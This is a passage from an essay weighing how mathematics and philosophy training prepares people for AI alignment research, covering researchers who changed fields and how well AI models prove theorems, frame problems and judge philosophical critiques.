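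That is a good reason for theorists to learn to run experiments, but experiments don't cover everything. No one can safely give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it takes it. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, researchers have to test something else, such as honesty in an artificial setting, and then judge what the result implies, which is conceptual work.

People also disagree about how much untestable theory alignment needs. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith was cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI capable of top-level alignment research without major untestable conceptual advances. If he is right, alignment needs fewer human theorists than some people think, though someone would still have to judge that AI's work. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human like philosophy*, he still accepts that alignment may need a lot of conceptual research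 but rejects the idea that it requires an AI whose values are "exactly right".

Another objection is that there may not be time. Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine in July that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking doctoral students because he worries that he would be preparing them for a career that may not exist. A student who started an American doctorate this autumn would be less than two years into it by the date he predicted, and might not yet have a thesis problem.

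His forecast weakens the case for spending five years learning to prove theorems more than the case for spending them learning which theorems matter, but it is only one person's forecast. If very powerful AI arrives in 2028, today's beginners will have to contribute with whatever they can learn in a few months. If it arrives in 2036, people who trained quickly in 2026 will have worked in the field for ten years, and it will matter a great deal whether anyone taught them to recognise a bad argument. Alignment researchers don't know which to expect, so they have a reason to train some people quickly and others over several years.

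The objection that seems most specific to mathematics is that alignment needs people to frame problems more than to solve them. A commenter on *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* recalls that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation in Berkeley, used to say that alignment looked like a programming problem but was more of a mathematics problem. Another commenter, who had been away from the subject for a couple of years, added that it might look like a mathematics problem but was more of a philosophical one. This second commenter thought that pointing people at the parts that matter had not worked, because few of them will spend years on an unresolved question without losing sight of its full scope.

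Mathematicians may be too fond of tidy problems. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes one who argues that many unsolved problems in AI safety are "substantively mathematical", but thinks his colleagues cope with heavy subjects by concentrating on "enticing little puzzles". A student who finds the smallest k at which two FairBots cooperate may be coping in the same way.

This counts against giving alignment students only gentle problems, but not against the doctorates as a whole. Philosophy students spend months turning a vague interest into a claim that someone could attack. Mathematicians sometimes work for years on definitions, as Grothendieck's students did. But departments award the degree for a finished piece of work, so a student who spends four years discovering that every available definition of "goal" is inadequate must still turn that finding into a thesis.

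### People who changed fields

The comparison is worth taking seriously mainly because mathematicians and philosophers have moved into alignment and used what they knew. Daniel Murfet left a permanent post at the University of Melbourne in early 2025 to direct AI safety research at Timaeus. He had worked on algebraic geometry, logic and, most recently, statistical learning theory, according to his MATS profile, *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. He now uses singular learning theory, which applies algebraic geometry to statistical models, to study how neural networks learn. He could apply a whole subject to alignment, but few students will happen to write a thesis in a field that alignment needs.

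Tsimerman has joined OpenAI's safety team, and BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time. He hopes that mathematicians can help explain how groups of AI agents behave, and can prove that complex systems won't act in unintended ways. He made a similar but much smaller move after his doctorate, when he looked for areas of mathematics where he could use tools that the experts there lacked, and took methods from André–Oort into Hodge theory, a different part of geometry.

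Some of Tsimerman's first work on AI risk, however, is a taxonomy of catastrophic scenarios, written with Andrew Critch, who proved the result about time-limited FairBots. A taxonomy is an attempt to organise a problem, and nobody can check it the way they would a proof. Tsimerman's record in number theory is excellent evidence that he can solve hard problems, but weaker evidence that he divides up the risks of AI in the right way.

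Levine seems to have brought with him mainly a habit of asking for definitions. He wants an AI system's goals and beliefs defined precisely enough that people could measure them. He also asks his colleagues to choose theorems partly for their benefit to people outside mathematics, which a mathematics doctorate doesn't normally teach. Carlsmith's philosophical training shows in how he handled the objection about signalling chemicals. He separated the thinking that produces an idea from the methods available for checking it, so he could accept the example without giving up his argument.

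A commenter on *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* is less enthusiastic, despite enjoying mathematics. The commenter agrees that mathematics is probably good training for alignment research because it teaches ways of thinking that are useful elsewhere, but would not recommend spending most of the training time on it. The post itself expresses more worry about what doesn't carry over, and says that some top mathematicians are joining OpenAI without having thought about the danger of human extinction for even five minutes.

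These are a handful of mostly successful people, and those who tried alignment and went back to number theory are less likely to have written about it. The handful's experience suggests that precision and persistence carry over, but most of them moved too recently to show whether their judgment about which problems matter also does.

### Who frames the problems when AI proves the theorems?

AFFINE's organisers expect people to hand much of alignment research over to AI. AI may be much worse at questions that nobody has stated properly, so the organisers expect finding the right questions to remain a human job, and they think it will determine how fast the research progresses. People would also still need to understand the problem, because it is very hard to evaluate intellectual work that you couldn't do yourself.

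The division of labour they describe already exists in places. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) says that once someone has written a theorem in Lean, an AI model can supply the proof and people can essentially trust it. People can then concentrate on whether the formal statement describes the right objects. Verifying that a statement is acceptable is hard, so AI also gets less feedback on writing statements than on proving them.

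AI agents also choose what to work on differently from human experts. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) compares what agents and experts do next in a shared project, and finds strong evidence that syntax, the form in which statements are written, disproportionately affects what the agents do. The difference could be useful if it leads agents to do laborious work that people avoid, but it is a reason not to let them set the agenda yet. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview with a Toronto mathematician, likewise reports that models can combine known techniques and search enormous spaces but still struggle to build theories and identify the right questions. The interview is from September, a month before OpenAI's mass release of papers by its models, so this assessment may already be out of date.

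Mathematicians often say that solving problems has always been only part of their job. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians, many of whom were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. Even some who expected AI to surpass them at every mathematical task denied that mathematics would then be "solved".

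Others think that AI makes technical skill more valuable than ever. A commenter on *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* observes that the big breakthroughs so far have come from strong professionals who ask models to prove important results, and that amateurs have gained less. On this view, you need to know a lot of mathematics to judge which statements are worth proving and to notice when a model has proved a weaker statement than the one you wanted.

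AFFINE's argument partly supports this. If people can't evaluate work they couldn't do, a theorist who can't follow a proof about FairBots will have trouble seeing what it assumes about the programs. Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but the theorist still has to understand the theorem. AI may therefore reduce the time students need to spend finding proofs without much reducing the mathematics they need to know.

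AI may also learn to frame problems, or at least to judge arguments about them. In 2025, Carlsmith thought the best models were better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He suggested that conceptual research might be easier to automate than experimental science, because nobody has to wait for a laboratory. Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models were generally better at ranking critiques. GPT-4o had an error score of 0.146 and the newer GPT-5 had 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing.

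But letting a model reason at length before answering hardly helped. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where they could check the answers, and that it didn't carry over to philosophical arguments. Claude Opus 4, one of the stronger models they tested, gave the critique of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs 0.9, though the human raters thought that critique worthless. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are far better at mathematics. A mentor could use the same 951 critiques to check in an afternoon whether they have improved as much at judging arguments.
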